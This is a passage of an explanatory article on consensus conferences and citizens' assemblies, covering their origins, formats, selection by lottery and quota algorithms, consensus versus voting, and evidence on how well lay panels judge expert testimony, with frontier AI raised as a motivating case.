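# Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies on technology and AI: lay panels, expert evidence and political authority

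## What are consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies?

Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies are meetings at which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, spend several days learning about a public issue, put their own questions to experts and then write recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament created to assess new technologies, held the first consensus conference with a lay panel in 1987. Organisers in many countries have since convened such panels on genetically modified food, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

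Britain's first consensus conference, held at Regent's College in London in November 1994, illustrates how such meetings work. A panel of sixteen people considered how the UK should regulate the genetic engineering of plants. They included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a school student, according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Over two earlier weekends, the panel had narrowed the subject to seven questions. For three days, in front of an audience and the press, they put those questions to people with very different stakes in the answers. According to Times Higher Education, these included a member of the committee that controlled the release of altered organisms, a man from the company Zeneca Seeds and a woman from Greenpeace. The panel then withdrew and wrote an eight-page summary without outside help.

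The usual argument for consulting lay people, which The Open University's *The consensus conference concept* takes from the Danish organiser Lars Klüver, is based on their values. Lay members learn a good deal during the process and may change their opinions, but organisers presume that their basic values stay the same, and that people with no political or professional interest in the outcome can speak for the public's values. The presumption is hard to test because opinions and values are difficult to distinguish.

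### The main formats

Political scientists call any such body a mini-public, meaning a small group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the wider population, who learn about and discuss a public question. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, say the group should be small enough for real discussion and representative enough to be democratic. By "representative" they mean only that the main social groups and points of view must be included, though not necessarily in their true proportions. The members are not elected.

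Even this weak condition excludes a good deal. When the British government consulted the public on genetically modified food in 2003, about 675 meetings were open to anyone. Open meetings tend to attract people who have already taken sides, so the organisers also ran ten small discussion groups as a cross-check. Goodin and Dryzek count only the small groups as mini-publics.

The formats have separate origins. Peter Dienel devised the planning cell in West Germany in the early 1970s to involve residents in town planning, and Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States at about the same time. James Fishkin introduced the deliberative poll in 1988. The citizens' assembly came last. British Columbia convened the first one in 2004, with 160 members, to recommend a voting system for the province.

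The comparison below draws on Hendriks's *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005) and on Goodin and Dryzek. It also uses averages from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, calculated from 289 cases up to 2020 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

| Format | Size | Length | Who sets the questions | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 15 | Two preparatory weekends, then a conference of about 4 days | The lay panel | A joint report, normally by consensus |
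| Citizens' jury | 12 to 24 in the original design; later versions often 30 to 45 | About 4 days | The commissioning body sets the task; jurors question the witnesses | Joint recommendations |
| Planning cell | About 25 per cell, with several cells on the same programme | 3 to 4 days | The commissioning body and the organisers | One report, compiled by the organisers from all the cells |
| Deliberative poll | Usually 200 to 500 | 1 to 2 days | Organisers write the survey; small groups frame questions for the experts | Survey answers before and after discussion |
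| Citizens' assembly | Usually 40 to 200; average 90 | About 19 days, spread over 11 months | The convening authority sets the remit; members can ask for more evidence | Recommendations passed by vote, with a detailed report |

These results are different kinds of evidence. A deliberative poll estimates what the whole population would think if everyone had the same chance to learn, and it is the only format here whose participants are presented as a statistical sample. A consensus conference of fifteen people cannot support such an estimate. It produces an argument, with conditions and reservations, that a mixed group of strangers was willing to sign. Planning cells fall somewhere between the two. A Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002, commissioned after outbreaks of mad cow disease, ran eighteen cells with 425 people. No one person could have followed all the discussions,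 so the organisers had to add the results together. Hendriks finds that reports made in this way contain more numbers and fewer qualifications than those that citizens write themselves.

Control over the questions matters at least as much as the size of the panel. Organisers choose the topics and speakers for a planning cell, whereas a consensus conference panel writes its own questions and picks its experts from a list. Hendriks thinks this leaves organisers less room to manipulate the outcome. It also lets the panel ask whether a technology is wanted at all, even if the sponsor wanted to hear only about how to regulate it.

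A body's name is a poor guide to its design. Česnulaitytė reclassified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries because they were designed like juries. The jury label had a bad reputation in Britain by the late 2000s, which she suspects is one reason later organisers preferred "assembly".

### From medical panels to lay panels

The consensus conference began in American medicine, with experts as the judges. In 1976 members of the US Congress were worried that expensive procedures, including coronary bypass surgery, had entered hospitals before anyone had properly studied their safety, benefits or cost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, commissioned a study of how it should respond. Perry, who led the study, recalled in *Consensus Development* (1988) that its central principle was for the NIH to seek a "technical consensus" on whether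 a treatment was safe and effective. The NIH would flag problems of cost and ethics but leave them to a second process. The first conference, on the detection of breast cancer, took place in September 1977.

The NIH modelled its consensus conferences on the "Science Court", a proposed tribunal in which scientists would sit as judges while advocates for each side cross-examined the other's evidence. Jacoby (1993) pointed out in *Consensus Development at NIH* that the agency kept the judges but dropped the cross-examination. Its panels of ten to sixteen consisted mainly of clinicians, researchers and statisticians, though NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* also provides for members who represent the concerns of the public. Jacoby thought the programme's narrow remit made it much less useful. He wrote that a 1987 conference on magnetic resonance imaging attracted little interest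 because it dealt with safety and effectiveness, when policymakers wanted to know whether the scanners were worth the money.

Denmark imported the format in 1983, first for medicine, and broadened the membership. Jorgensen, in *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, described a "questioning panel" of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives, which questioned a separate group of specialists. At the first Danish conference, held in public before any panel of ordinary citizens had met, the panel declined to recommend breast screening for all women because it found no good evidence that screening worked. The specialists present disagreed and were unhappy with the result. Denmark did not introduce general screening in the years that followed, although Jorgensen cautioned that many other things influence such a decision.

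The Danish Board of Technology grew out of different disputes, first over nuclear energy and then, in the 1980s, over biotechnology and computers. Parliament passed the law creating the Board on 31 May 1985 by only 72 votes to 63. Folketingstidende (1985), the official record of the Danish parliament, shows that the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and two parties further to the left voted in favour, while the Conservatives, the Liberals and three smaller parties voted against. It also records a Social Democratic member telling the chamber two days earlier that the new body would inform both the parties in parliament and the public about the good and bad sides of new technology. The Board began work in 1986. Its job was to organise assessments and public debate rather than to serve as an expert panel, as Horst and Irwin (2010) stress in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*.

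The idea of handing an assessment to complete novices arose over beers one Friday afternoon, according to Visscher's *How to involve ordinary citizens in complex political decisions* (2012), which draws on a conversation with Klüver, who managed the first conference. That conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture, a current political issue. In May of that year, a parliamentary committee backed a national research programme in biotechnology and proposed 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment, to be managed by the Board (Folketingstidende, *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning*, 1987).

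The Danes kept the basic American format of a few days in public, a panel separate from its witnesses and a written statement at the end, but they filled the panel with lay people and brought back cross-examination. Sclove organised an American version but could not afford to keep most of the experts for a second day, so he had to leave out the cross-examination, which he regretted. He argued that questioning all the experts together lets lay members use them to challenge one another and so reach a better judgement of their own.

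Hendriks reports that the Danish conference was designed to give policymakers a better understanding of the social setting of a new technology and to stimulate informed public debate. Neither aim requires anyone to follow the panel's recommendations. A conference that parliament ignored could still achieve the second aim by making public debate better informed, so the Danish record is hard to use as evidence of how a panel with real power would perform.

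Other countries soon copied the method. By mid-1999 Health Canada counted about 30 such panels in a dozen countries, 18 of them run by the Danish Board. In 2005 Hendriks put the total at 50 or more in 16 countries, with gene technology in food and medical testing the most common subject. In March 1999 alone, Australia, Canada and Denmark had panels on food biotechnology. Sponsors included the Science Museum and a research council in Britain, and universities, foundations and advocacy groups elsewhere. Few had the Danish Board's regular contact with a parliament.

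The Board lost its public status in 2012 and carried on as a private foundation. It has used the name Democracy X since 2024, according to EPTA, a network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. EPTA also lists a 2026 project in which the foundation asks citizens what they hope for and fear from an AI assistant for Danish public services.

### Four degrees of authority

How much force a panel's report has depends largely on what the authorities committed themselves to before the panel met. There are four degrees:

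1. Advice only: the authority receives the report and may ignore it.
2. A duty to respond: the authority must answer the recommendations in public, but may reject them.
3. A promise to follow the result or put it to a vote: the authority ties its own hands in advance.
4. A binding decision: the panel's conclusion takes effect without anyone else's approval.

Most mini-publics have had the first degree. After the London conference of 1994, the head of the research council that helped organise it congratulated the panel and promised only that his council would take the findings into account in its funding discussions. Denmark came close to the second degree, since people expected parliament and the parties to reply to a consensus conference, but Goodin and Dryzek note that no law obliged them to. British Columbia's assembly of 2004 is the standard example of the third. The provincial government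 promised beforehand to hold a referendum on any new voting system the assembly recommended, and it did. Since ancient Greece, hardly any assemblies chosen by lot have had the fourth degree, which is the power to decide in place of elected representatives.

Authority in this sense differs from uptake, which is what public authorities or companies do with the recommendations. Either can occur without the other. Danish panels with no formal power preceded changes in the law, while British Columbia's assembly had a guaranteed right to put its proposal to voters, who did not approve it.

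### Why frontier AI raises the question of who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Risk tolerance is how much risk of a given harm a person, company or society is willing to accept.

Many technologies are hard to understand but fairly harmless, and most people happily leave them to engineers. Others are dangerous in ways anyone can grasp, so voters can argue about speed limits without studying mechanics. The difficulty comes when a technology is both hard to understand and dangerous. Few people can then estimate the risk, and many of them may work for the companies that build the technology, while the harm could fall on people who neither built it nor profited from it.

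Even a good estimate of a risk does not settle whether to take it. Two engineers may agree that a system has one chance in a thousand of failing badly and still disagree about whether to switch it on, because they differ over what the benefits are worth or who would have to bear the loss. Their training gives them no special standing to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The NIH kept this kind of question apart from its technical consensus in 1977, and the Danes put it to lay people ten years later. But lay members cannot answer it until they have some idea of how large the risk is, and for that they depend on experts, some of whom have a stake in the answer.

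## How is a lay panel chosen, and how does it reach recommendations?

Organisers of a lay panel make many of the important decisions before its members meet. They settle the subject, draw up a list of possible experts and decide which volunteers will join the panel. The whole process takes about a year for a consensus conference, or seven months if rushed, according to a manual from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University.

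### The Danish procedure, step by step

Every year the Danish Board of Technology asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, describes how the Board's governors cut well over 100 suggestions to 20, had staff write a two-page report on each, and then chose six or seven projects. Only one or two a year became consensus conferences. According to the Board's description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, a suitable topic is current, depends on expert knowledge, has clear limits and raises unsettled questions of attitude. The Board held 22 conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects including food irradiation, infertility and road pricing.

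The next step is to form a planning committee of five or six people who know the subject and disagree about it. UNU-CRIS suggests drawing them from regulators, scientists, companies and campaign groups, and members should speak for themselves, not their employers. The committee checks the briefing material for balance, approves the make-up of the lay panel and lists the best experts. The panel then chooses its experts mostly from that list.

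The Board wrote to 1,000 or 2,000 randomly selected adults, and those interested replied with a letter about themselves and why they wanted to take part. Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010) reports that the Board shortlisted about 120 to 150 applicants, then chose a panel of 14. It looked for a mix of ages, occupations, education and regions, with both sexes represented, so selection was random only at the invitation stage. Some panels involved no random selection. According to an account from the Context Institute, the Danish Board advertised for volunteers in newspapers and chose people with no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it. The organisers of Britain's 1994 conference also advertised in regional papers, according to The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*.

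In the UNU-CRIS timetable, a journalist writes the briefing material, the planning committee corrects it, and the panel receives it about two weeks before its first weekend. At that weekend, about eleven weeks before the conference, members learn the basics and sort their questions into six to eight themes. The staff then look up any factual questions that nobody there could answer. At the second weekend, a month later, the panel settles the final questions and says what kinds of expert it wants to hear.

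The sources are less clear about who makes the final choice of experts. UNU-CRIS says at one point that the panel selects them, but its timetable leaves the final decision on who answers which question to the planning committee. The Danish Board said only that the citizens "participate in choosing the experts". The prepared list seldom covers everything the panel asks for, so staff have to find more experts in the few weeks that remain. Each expert receives one or two of the panel's questions and sends a written answer two weeks before the conference.

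On the first day of the conference, 12 to 15 experts give their answers, which can take six to eight hours including questions. The panel then meets to list what is still unclear. On the second morning it cross-examines the experts, and the audience usually gets a turn. The panel then withdraws to write its report. A facilitator, or neutral chair, keeps the discussion going and helps the panel work together without steering it towards a conclusion, while someone else takes down the text. In the three-day version the panel writes through the evening and often into the early hours, while the four-day version allows an extra day.

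On the last morning the panel reads its report aloud to the experts, politicians and press. The experts may correct factual mistakes but cannot change the panel's opinions. At some conferences, according to Hendriks, the experts may reply more fully, and the panel may then revise its text. The organisers issue a press release with the main recommendations and send the conclusions to members of parliament. The Danish Board sometimes then paid for local debates, with lists of speakers and material that set out the different sides. Hendriks put the cost of one conference at $70,000 to $200,000 in 2005.

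### What a citizens' assembly does differently

A hundred people cannot write a report together as fifteen can, because an hour shared equally would give each person 36 seconds to speak. Assemblies therefore do most of their work at tables of seven or eight, each usually with its own facilitator, and come together to hear speakers and compare results. Some organisers regularly change who sits in each group. German planning cells do this with groups of five, and Hendriks says the changes are meant to stop factions and hierarchies from forming.

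Panels also draft their recommendations in parts. For citizens' juries with complicated tasks, UNU-CRIS recommends that small groups each draft one part, staff type up the drafts, and the whole panel review the wording before approving anything. Larger assemblies can use the same method.

The rules for the final vote differ between panels. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion among other subjects, decided by a simple majority of the members voting. The newDemocracy Foundation, which runs panels in Australia, usually requires 80% support for a recommendation to go into the main report. Some organisers let members who lose a vote add a minority report explaining what they disagree with and why.

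DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* nevertheless defines an assembly by its search for "common ground", so assemblies differ from the Danish model in degree. Both seek agreement, but assemblies have a way to finish without it.

### What chance does to a small panel

If organisers drew 15 names at random from the whole population and everyone agreed to come, a group that makes up 10% of the population would still be missing from the panel about 21% of the time. Each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone outside the group, so the chance that all 15 do is 0.9 to the power of 15 (0.206). Another 34% of the time, the group would have exactly one member, who would have to put its case alone. With 150 seats, the chance that the group is missing falls to about one in seven million. These figures support Involve's *Consensus conference*, which lists the possible exclusion of minorities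 among the weaknesses of the Danish format.

The margin of error shows how little a vote on a small panel reveals about public opinion. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an evenly split vote, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 15 people and 8 points with 150. A panel that divides eight to seven could have come from a population in which two thirds held the view of the panel's minority.

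The same formula supports a high voting threshold. In an assembly of 100, a vote of 55 to 45 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a second assembly might well have voted the other way. A vote of 80 to 20 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance in selecting the members is very unlikely to have produced that majority on its own.

Even these margins are too small, because they account only for chance in who took part. The formula assumes that members reach their views independently, but assembly members spend weeks persuading one another, and one forceful speaker or badly chosen expert can move many votes at once.

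### Correcting for the people who decline

Typically, only 2% to 5% of people invited to join a panel accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. Organisers correct for this with stratified selection, a lottery with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education.

In a population where half the adults have degrees, organisers might write to 10,000 people and get 240 graduate and 60 non-graduate volunteers. A simple lottery for 30 places would give every volunteer a 10% chance and produce a panel of about 24 graduates and 6 non-graduates. A quota of 15 from each group would make the panel match the population's share of graduates, but the volunteers' chances would then be unequal, at 6.25% for a graduate (15 in 240) and 25% for a non-graduate (15 in 60).

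About 5,000 people in each group received a letter, and each group got 15 seats, so the chance that someone who received a letter would end up on the panel was about 0.3% in both groups. The selection looks unfair to graduates only if volunteers alone are compared, because graduates were more likely to volunteer and the quota offset this.

With only one kind of quota, organisers can hold two separate draws, but real panels have several kinds. The ten panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight. Someone who could fill a scarce place for young people may also be a graduate, when the places for graduates are already full. Earlier selection programs dealt with this by adding one person at a time and avoiding anyone who seemed likely to cause a clash later. They usually found a panel that met the quotas, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

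Volunteers' chances of selection could be very uneven. In one case, 312 volunteers competed for 35 seats, so the average chance was 11.2%, but the older program that Flanigan and colleagues tested gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.32%. Those with the lowest chances tended to have several traits that were common among the volunteers, so places were short in every category they belonged to.

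Flanigan and colleagues thought that such people, unlike the graduates in the example above, had not made up for it by volunteering more often. In the typical case, the unluckiest volunteers had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being chosen. To compensate, they would have had to accept invitations a hundred times as often as the average person, which is impossible if 2% of people accept on average.

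### What selection algorithms try to equalise

Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement, LEXIMIN, which raises the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as far as the quotas permit, then the second lowest, and so on. The program starts with some panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest lottery over them. It keeps adding panels and recalculating until no further panel would make the lottery fairer. In the case with 312 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.32% to 6.7%. It was fairer than the older program in all ten cases, and much fairer in nine. The Danish Board of Technology is among the organisations that have used it.

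Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For a panel in Michigan, they turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits. A volunteer who appeared on 67 of the panels could see that their chance of being chosen was 6.7%, without having to trust the software or the people who ran it.

However, quotas give volunteers a reason to lie. In the example with 300 volunteers, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance from 6.25% to nearly 25%. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that LEXIMIN can make this much worse. It raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so someone who guesses which combination of traits is scarce and claims to have it may be able to guarantee themselves a seat. Keeping the highest chance as low as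 possible protects against this but often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, called Goldilocks, penalises both extremes. In its basic form, it chooses the lottery with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

A perfectly equal lottery scores 2. The panel of 15 graduates and 15 non-graduates scores 2.5 + 1.6, or 4.1. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks usually brought both the highest and the lowest chances of selection close to the best achievable values.

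Equal chances may still be the wrong goal, or at least not the only one. A lottery can give every volunteer a fair chance while using only a few different panels, so that certain people always serve together and others never do. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes instead that every panel that meets the quotas should be equally likely. For a panel of 30, this could be done by drawing 30 names, checking them against the quotas, and, if they fail, putting them all back and drawing again. That would take far too long in practice, but the paper's program gets the same result by a faster method, and did so for 78 of 86 real selections.

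Their method gives people less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN does, unless organisers add a step to correct this, but its panels tend to contain a greater variety of combinations of traits. Ordinary quotas do not guarantee this variety. A panel of 30 that must be half male and half graduate could meet both quotas with 15 men with degrees and 15 women without.

Choosing between these programs is partly a value judgement, since organisers have to decide how much equality among volunteers to give up for other benefits. But all of them select only from people who volunteered, and this probably matters more than the differences between the programs.

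### What quotas cannot correct

In the earlier example, 60 non-graduates volunteered and about 4,940 did not. The quota ensures that non-graduates hold half the seats, but it cannot make those 60 typical of the rest. They may be more interested in politics, more trusting of officials or less busy. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteer pools as heavily self-selected on ideology as well as demographic traits. It also notes that some members drop out on or around the first day, which can upset quotas that the panel originally met. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot that responds to the LEXIMIN paper, is blunter and says that quotas "supposedly compensate" for an unrepresentative pool.

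Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether balancing a panel by age, education and party also balances its opinions. They used data from 1,151 people in Britain who had said how concerned they were about climate change. They drew 250 panels of 40 by each of several methods and measured how far the mix of concern on each panel differed from the mix in the whole group. The table converts their averages into the number of panel members who would have to be replaced for the two to match.

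| How the panel of 40 was drawn | Seats out of place |
|---|---|
| Simple lottery | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same quotas, plus party | 3.6 |
| The same quotas, plus party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did not improve the balance of opinion, and party quotas improved it very little, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. Only a direct quota on concern made much difference. Kalayci and colleagues treated their respondents as the whole population and measured only how far panels differed from it by chance, so the experiment does not show how well quotas correct a biased pool. Still, if party is such a weak predictor of climate concern, a party quota is unlikely to correct a pool in which worried people were more likely to volunteer.

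One remedy is to add a quota for attitudes to the topic, but organisers have to know in advance which attitude matters. This is easier to identify for climate change than for a new technology, on which many people may have no settled opinion and might change their minds during the first weekend. Each extra quota also makes the others harder to meet, especially with only 15 seats. A separate question is whether people accept a panel because its members resemble them. When Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents to choose between imaginary members, shared politics affected their choices more than any demographic trait did.

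A single panel cannot represent very small groups in proportion to their size, because a group that makes up 2% of the population is entitled to less than a third of a seat on a panel of 15. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) considers permanent bodies whose panels rotate, where such groups could take turns holding a seat.

### Consensus or a vote

The Board says a Danish panel "strives to find unanimous formulations". In *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), Tanja Perko says this kind of consensus emerges as members work towards a shared understanding, and distinguishes it from a majority vote and a negotiation. In a negotiation, members who dislike genetically modified crops might accept them in exchange for stricter labelling. A Danish panel is supposed to keep talking until it finds a position that all its members actually hold.

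Critics doubt that lay panels should aim for consensus. Horst and Irwin quote Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people disagree. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further and argues that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics and that a show of consensus only hides it.

Under the Danish timetable, a panel member who still objects to the draft at two in the morning has strong reason to give in, because the drafting is "mentally and emotionally draining", according to UNU-CRIS, and politicians and reporters are due in a few hours. A fourth day makes giving in less likely.

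Horst and Irwin offer a partial defence by tracing the Danish idea of consensus to N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who believed that ordinary Danes could work out the common good by talking together as equals. In this tradition, consensus means looking at a question from the point of view of the whole society, and lay people are especially suited to this because they are not tied to one field of knowledge. Members are therefore supposed to ask what would be best for everyone, a question that counting their individual preferences would not answer.

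This idea demands more than unanimity, but panels do not necessarily live up to it. Readers of a report that everyone signed can't tell whether the doubters were persuaded or worn down. The idea also relies on a sense of belonging to one people, and Horst and Irwin warn that countries without it may not be able to borrow the method. Even in Denmark, the Council of Ethics, an expert body meant to reach consensus, struggled to do so and often had to report its members' disagreements.

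Consensus can still give a small minority more power than a vote does. One member out of 15 can hold up a sentence until the others change it, whereas ten members out of 100 cannot block a recommendation that needs 80 votes. But the lone member has to withstand pressure from 14 tired people. A minority report is easier on dissenters because they can lose the vote and still publish their reasons.

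## Can lay members judge technical evidence, and how far do experts steer them?

Lay members usually learn about the subject during a panel. It is harder to test whether they can tell sound technical claims from unsound ones, because researchers seldom have an independent way to know which conclusion about a disputed technology is right. Most studies measure something simpler, such as what members remember, how their opinions change, or whether discussion makes a group more extreme.

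The people who evaluate lay panels tend to favour them. Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, quotes the social scientist Steve Rayner, who complained that nearly all evaluations come from organisers or from researchers already committed to the techniques. Fishkin, who introduced the deliberative poll, has co-written many of the studies of it. The academics who ran the first national American forum based on the Danish model also evaluated it.

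### What members learn

For that forum, held in March 2008, six universities in different parts of the United States each convened a panel on technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). The 74 members received a 61-page briefing and $500 each. Every panel met in person for a weekend. Members from all six sites then joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, before each panel met again and wrote its own report.

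Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, gave the members six multiple-choice questions before and after the forum. The average number of correct answers rose from 4.0 to 5.3. He also calculated a score that allowed for guessing. A correct answer earned no points if it was a guess, two if the member felt very confident, and one otherwise. A confident wrong answer lost a point. On this scale, which runs from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

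The questions were mostly about vocabulary, such as what nanotechnology refers to and what a "transhumanist" is. Someone could answer all six correctly and still be unable to judge a safety study. Members' scores also didn't explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. Cobb suspects that the facts he tested had little bearing on the opinions he asked about. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

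### Does the discussion change their opinions?

Deliberative polls offer better evidence on this because some have a control group. At America in One Room, in 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues and questioning experts, while a separate group answered the same survey without attending. In *Is deliberation an antidote to extreme partisan polarization*, James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn found that the parties' supporters who attended moved closer together on policy and felt more warmly towards each other. *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 paper that uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI chatbots influence people's views, limits the effect to complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones tied to people's identities.

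Comparing participants with a control group measures the effect of the whole event, including the briefing, the journey and weeks of paying more attention to the news. *An Experiment within a Deliberative Poll*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, isolated the effect of the discussions. Participants from New Haven, Connecticut, and surrounding towns considered a local airport's expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. A random half discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue-sharing first. Halfway through, everyone had read the same material and travelled to the same place, but each half had discussed only one of the issues. Discussion changed opinions about revenue-sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions about the airport, which was already a well-known dispute.

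New technologies are usually more like revenue-sharing. In Cobb's figures, most members had no opinion before the 2008 forum on whether the benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement would outweigh the risks.

| Opinion on human enhancement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks greater than benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits greater than risks | 23% | 46% |
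| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Some people who seemed to change their minds were forming an opinion for the first time. Hamlett and colleagues report that the share who thought insurers should pay for enhancements fell from 74% to 55%, but those percentages leave out the undecided. When Cobb includes them, support for making insurers pay barely changes, from 40% to 38%, while the share who thought individuals should pay rises from 14% to 32%.

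Members distinguished between uses of the technology. Opposition to implants that would send information from one brain to another rose from 30% to 51%, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%. If members had simply adopted their speakers' enthusiasm or alarm, their views would probably have moved the same way on both. Still, organisers could most easily steer people who begin with no opinion and get most of their information from one briefing and a few experts.

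### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans. Members in the minority hear more arguments for the other side because more people hold that view, and some give way. Experiments in which liberals and conservatives met separately have produced this result. Lay panels differ because organisers deliberately mix the members and facilitators encourage quiet members to speak.

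Cobb checked whether each of the six American panels moved further in its original direction and whether its members' opinions grew more alike. On the balance of risks and benefits, only the Arizona panel moved as Sunstein's theory predicts, and the change was small enough to be due to chance. Four panels that were already hopeful about a technology became slightly more so, but this could also be due to chance. Hamlett and colleagues concluded that the panels had avoided group polarization.

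That is a strong conclusion to draw from panels of 9 to 15 members, many of whom had no initial opinion for Cobb to compare with their later views. The largest rise in worry, in California, is based on three people. Cobb also notes that members who don't care much about a topic feel little social pressure over it, and that a forum on a topic like stem cells might have gone differently.

Deliberative polls provide more evidence. *Deliberative Distortions*, which Fishkin co-wrote, examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular drift to extremes. But participants in these polls answer privately, so they don't face the same pressure to agree as members of a consensus conference. The 2008 forum is more useful for studying that pressure because its panels wrote joint reports and members then filled in individual questionnaires. About 81% personally endorsed almost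 every major point in their panel's report, and only 3% objected to many of them.

Averages can hide many changes of opinion in opposite directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) instead examines the quality of the arguments, and links changes of opinion after deliberation to members' selective acceptance of well-reasoned ones. This comes closer to testing judgement than a vocabulary quiz does. The link is an association, though, and a well-reasoned argument can rest on a factual mistake that no other member can spot.

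### Scheufele's case against panels

Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*, reviewed research on consensus conferences, deliberative polls and public meetings, and concluded that they mostly fall short of their supporters' hopes. He noted that in one early deliberative poll, only 300 of the 869 people first interviewed took part, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed away. The 2008 forum, which recruited through advertisements, was also unrepresentative. According to Hamlett and colleagues' figures, 41% of its members called themselves liberal and 14% conservative, compared with 25% and 36% of Americans.

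Scheufele also objects that some members speak much more than others. In a deliberative poll with groups of 15 to 20 people, the five most talkative members of each group made more than half of the comments, and the five quietest made less than 8%. If everyone had spoken equally often, any five members would have made between a quarter and a third of the comments.

He also doubted that the benefits reach anyone who does not attend. American newspapers rarely covered public meetings on science, and organisers moderate and brief panels so carefully that the results show little about how people ordinarily discuss technology. He feared that panels would widen the knowledge gap between more and less educated people. He would rather build a balanced public debate in the media and in everyday conversation.

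Some of this evidence comes from meetings that were not mini-publics. For instance, Scheufele cites turnout of 7.6% at Massachusetts town meetings, which any registered voter could attend. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that when few people vote, those who do will probably resemble the population less closely than a well-drawn stratified sample would. *Deliberative Distortions* similarly objects to using studies of everyday political talk to judge discussions designed to improve on it.

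The figures on who speaks are harder to dismiss, since they come from a real deliberative poll. The best reply is that people who talk more don't necessarily persuade the others. *Deliberative Distortions* also found no strong or regular tendency for groups to move towards the opinions of their socially advantaged members. Scheufele inferred the knowledge gap from national surveys and did not measure it on panels. His objection about reach is the most convincing, though it matters less to a parliament that wants advice than to one that hopes to educate the public.

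### Do separate panels reach similar conclusions?

If panels considering the same question reached opposite conclusions, it would be hard to defend relying on any one of them. In March 1999, Denmark, Canada and Australia each held a consensus conference on food biotechnology. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared the three and concluded that the model "travels well", meaning that it was useful in countries with different institutions and cultures. The model could be useful in all three countries even if their panels reached different verdicts.

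Panels on genetically modified crops have raised some of the same concerns in different countries. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, reports that the Danish panel of 1999 wanted further safety measures, ethical assessment and action to stop "monopolistic companies" from controlling the products. A French panel warned in 1998 that control by multinationals could threaten farmers' independence, and Britain's panel of 1994 opposed any extension of patent rights. The British and French panels both wanted labels on modified food and accepted the crops on conditions, although some French members favoured a moratorium until the government had met their panel's conditions.

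The six American panels of 2008 allow a closer comparison because they had the same task in the same month. All six wanted effective regulation and better public information. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access. Four wanted to give ethicists a formal role in decisions. Only three raised possible military uses or harm to the environment, and only three wanted to protect people's right to refuse an enhancement.

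The agreement among the six panels is less impressive than it looks, because the panels were not independent. They shared a briefing and a set of experts, and their members spent up to 18 hours online together. Few people would oppose the points on which all six agreed, either. A panel might reliably ask for "effective regulation" but still be unpredictable on a narrower question, such as how likely a harm must be before a product is banned.

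### A Danish panel questions the economists

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day conference on environmental economics, particularly on putting a price on nature so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting it. Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007) draws on the conference documents, an interview with the project coordinator and his own attendance.

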